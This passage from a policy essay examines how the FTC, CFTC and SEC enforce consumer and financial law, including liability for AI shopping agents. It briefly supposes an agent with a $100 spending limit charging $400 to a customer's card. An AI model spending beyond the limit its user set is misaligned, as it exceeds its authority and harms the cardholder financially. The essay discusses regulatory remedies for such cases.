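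The FTC has won a similar argument in a case that didn't involve AI. In 2014 it sued Amazon for charging parents for purchases that children made inside apps, often without a password. A judge ruled in 2016 that Amazon had billed account holders without their informed consent, and the company later agreed to make refunds available for up to $70 million of purchases. The ruling gives the FTC a good starting point for a case about AI agents, because in both situations a company charges a card for something the cardholder never approved. One difference is that an agent's user did choose to give it access.

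The FTC has also acted on how an AI system worked in practice. In December 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition. The system had wrongly matched customers to suspected shoplifters, and staff had followed, searched or accused some of them. The FTC considered it unfair that the chain had failed to test the system and prevent harm. Rite Aid settled, so the order created no precedent, but it shows that a company can be responsible for what its software leads staff to do.

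The FTC's current investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI could go further. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

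Questions about safety incidents concern conduct, not only advertising. But as of early December, the FTC does not appear to have charged either company, and a settlement might again leave the law unclear. So far the main US ruling on a shopping agent's conduct comes from Amazon's private lawsuit against Perplexity, and that ruling doesn't decide who pays for an agent's mistakes.

### The CFTC's promise to stop

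CFTC chairman Michael Selig told a derivatives industry conference on 9 March 2026 that his agency would not "regulate through enforcement", as Chmiel (2026) reports in *CFTC Chief Just Said "We Do Not Decide What You Should Trade"*. He told enforcement staff to focus on fraud, abuse and manipulation, and wanted the agency to make policy through formal rules.

The change had begun before he arrived. The CFTC brought 56 new enforcement actions in 2024 and 10 in 2025 (Payne and Newman, 2025, *How CFTC Enforcement Shifted In 2025 And What's Next*). Six of those 10 came from a drive to clear old compliance matters that had harmed no customers. None concerned crypto. Penalties also fell. Several firms paid $500,000 for business conversations on unapproved channels, while firms in similar earlier cases had paid between $1 million and $100 million.

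Enforcement policy can reverse completely, as it did for prediction markets. Polymarket paid a $1.4 million penalty in 2022 for running an unregistered market and left the US market. In July 2025 the CFTC dropped a later investigation of the company, and in November it allowed Polymarket to return as a regulated exchange. The CFTC also dropped its appeal against Kalshi, which had won the right to offer election contracts. Both companies got workable terms, but Polymarket had spent more than three years out of the US market.

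Selig also promised fewer no-action letters. *CFTC Chairman Michael Selig Unveils the Agency's Comprehensive Regulatory Agenda* (Giancarlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a note from his former law firm, summarises his objection to relief that can "easily change with the political winds". The objection was reasonable, but eight days later his staff issued the letter to Phantom, and in September they extended similar relief to other software providers. An agency that stops making policy through enforcement may therefore use informal instruments more, because companies still want answers and formal rules are still slow.

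### Whether letters need lawsuits behind them

Phantom accepted ten conditions, including shared liability with its partners, to get a no-action letter from the CFTC. The agency had just brought its fewest cases in years, which should have made the letter less valuable. Phantom may have wanted protection from future chairmen. The government generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so without the letter, the CFTC could have penalised Phantom in early 2031 for conduct in March 2026. By then, the president who takes office in January 2029 will have been in power for two years. Exchanges and brokers may also have wanted to see the letter before working with Phantom.

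Companies therefore need to believe that someone will eventually enforce the law, even if it isn't the current leadership. That is harder to believe after a year in which the SEC dropped its main registration cases and the FTC cancelled one of its own orders. A company that expects the same leniency from every future administration would have little reason to accept spending caps or report its customers' losses.

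Fear of a lawsuit makes companies look for a legally safe way to operate, but the regulator also has to offer one on workable terms. In early 2021 the SEC offered brokers five years of protection from enforcement over how they held crypto securities. One condition was that they deal only in those securities. By the time of the Third Circuit case, Coinbase could identify only one firm that had managed to register on the SEC's terms, even though the agency was suing much of the industry. Judge Bibas noted that other brokers had registered in the ordinary way and then learned that they could handle only Bitcoin and Ether.

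UK regulators are trying to combine guidance on agents with warnings that they will use their enforcement powers. The FTC could do the same for payments. It could state that it is unfair to charge customers for purchases above the limit they set for an agent, explain how companies can comply, and sue the first large company that refuses refunds. Such a case would fit the agency's current approach better than the Rytr case did. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* expects the FTC to require evidence of consumer harm before it calls a practice unfair. If an agent with a $100 limit spent $400, the charge would appear on the customer's card statement.
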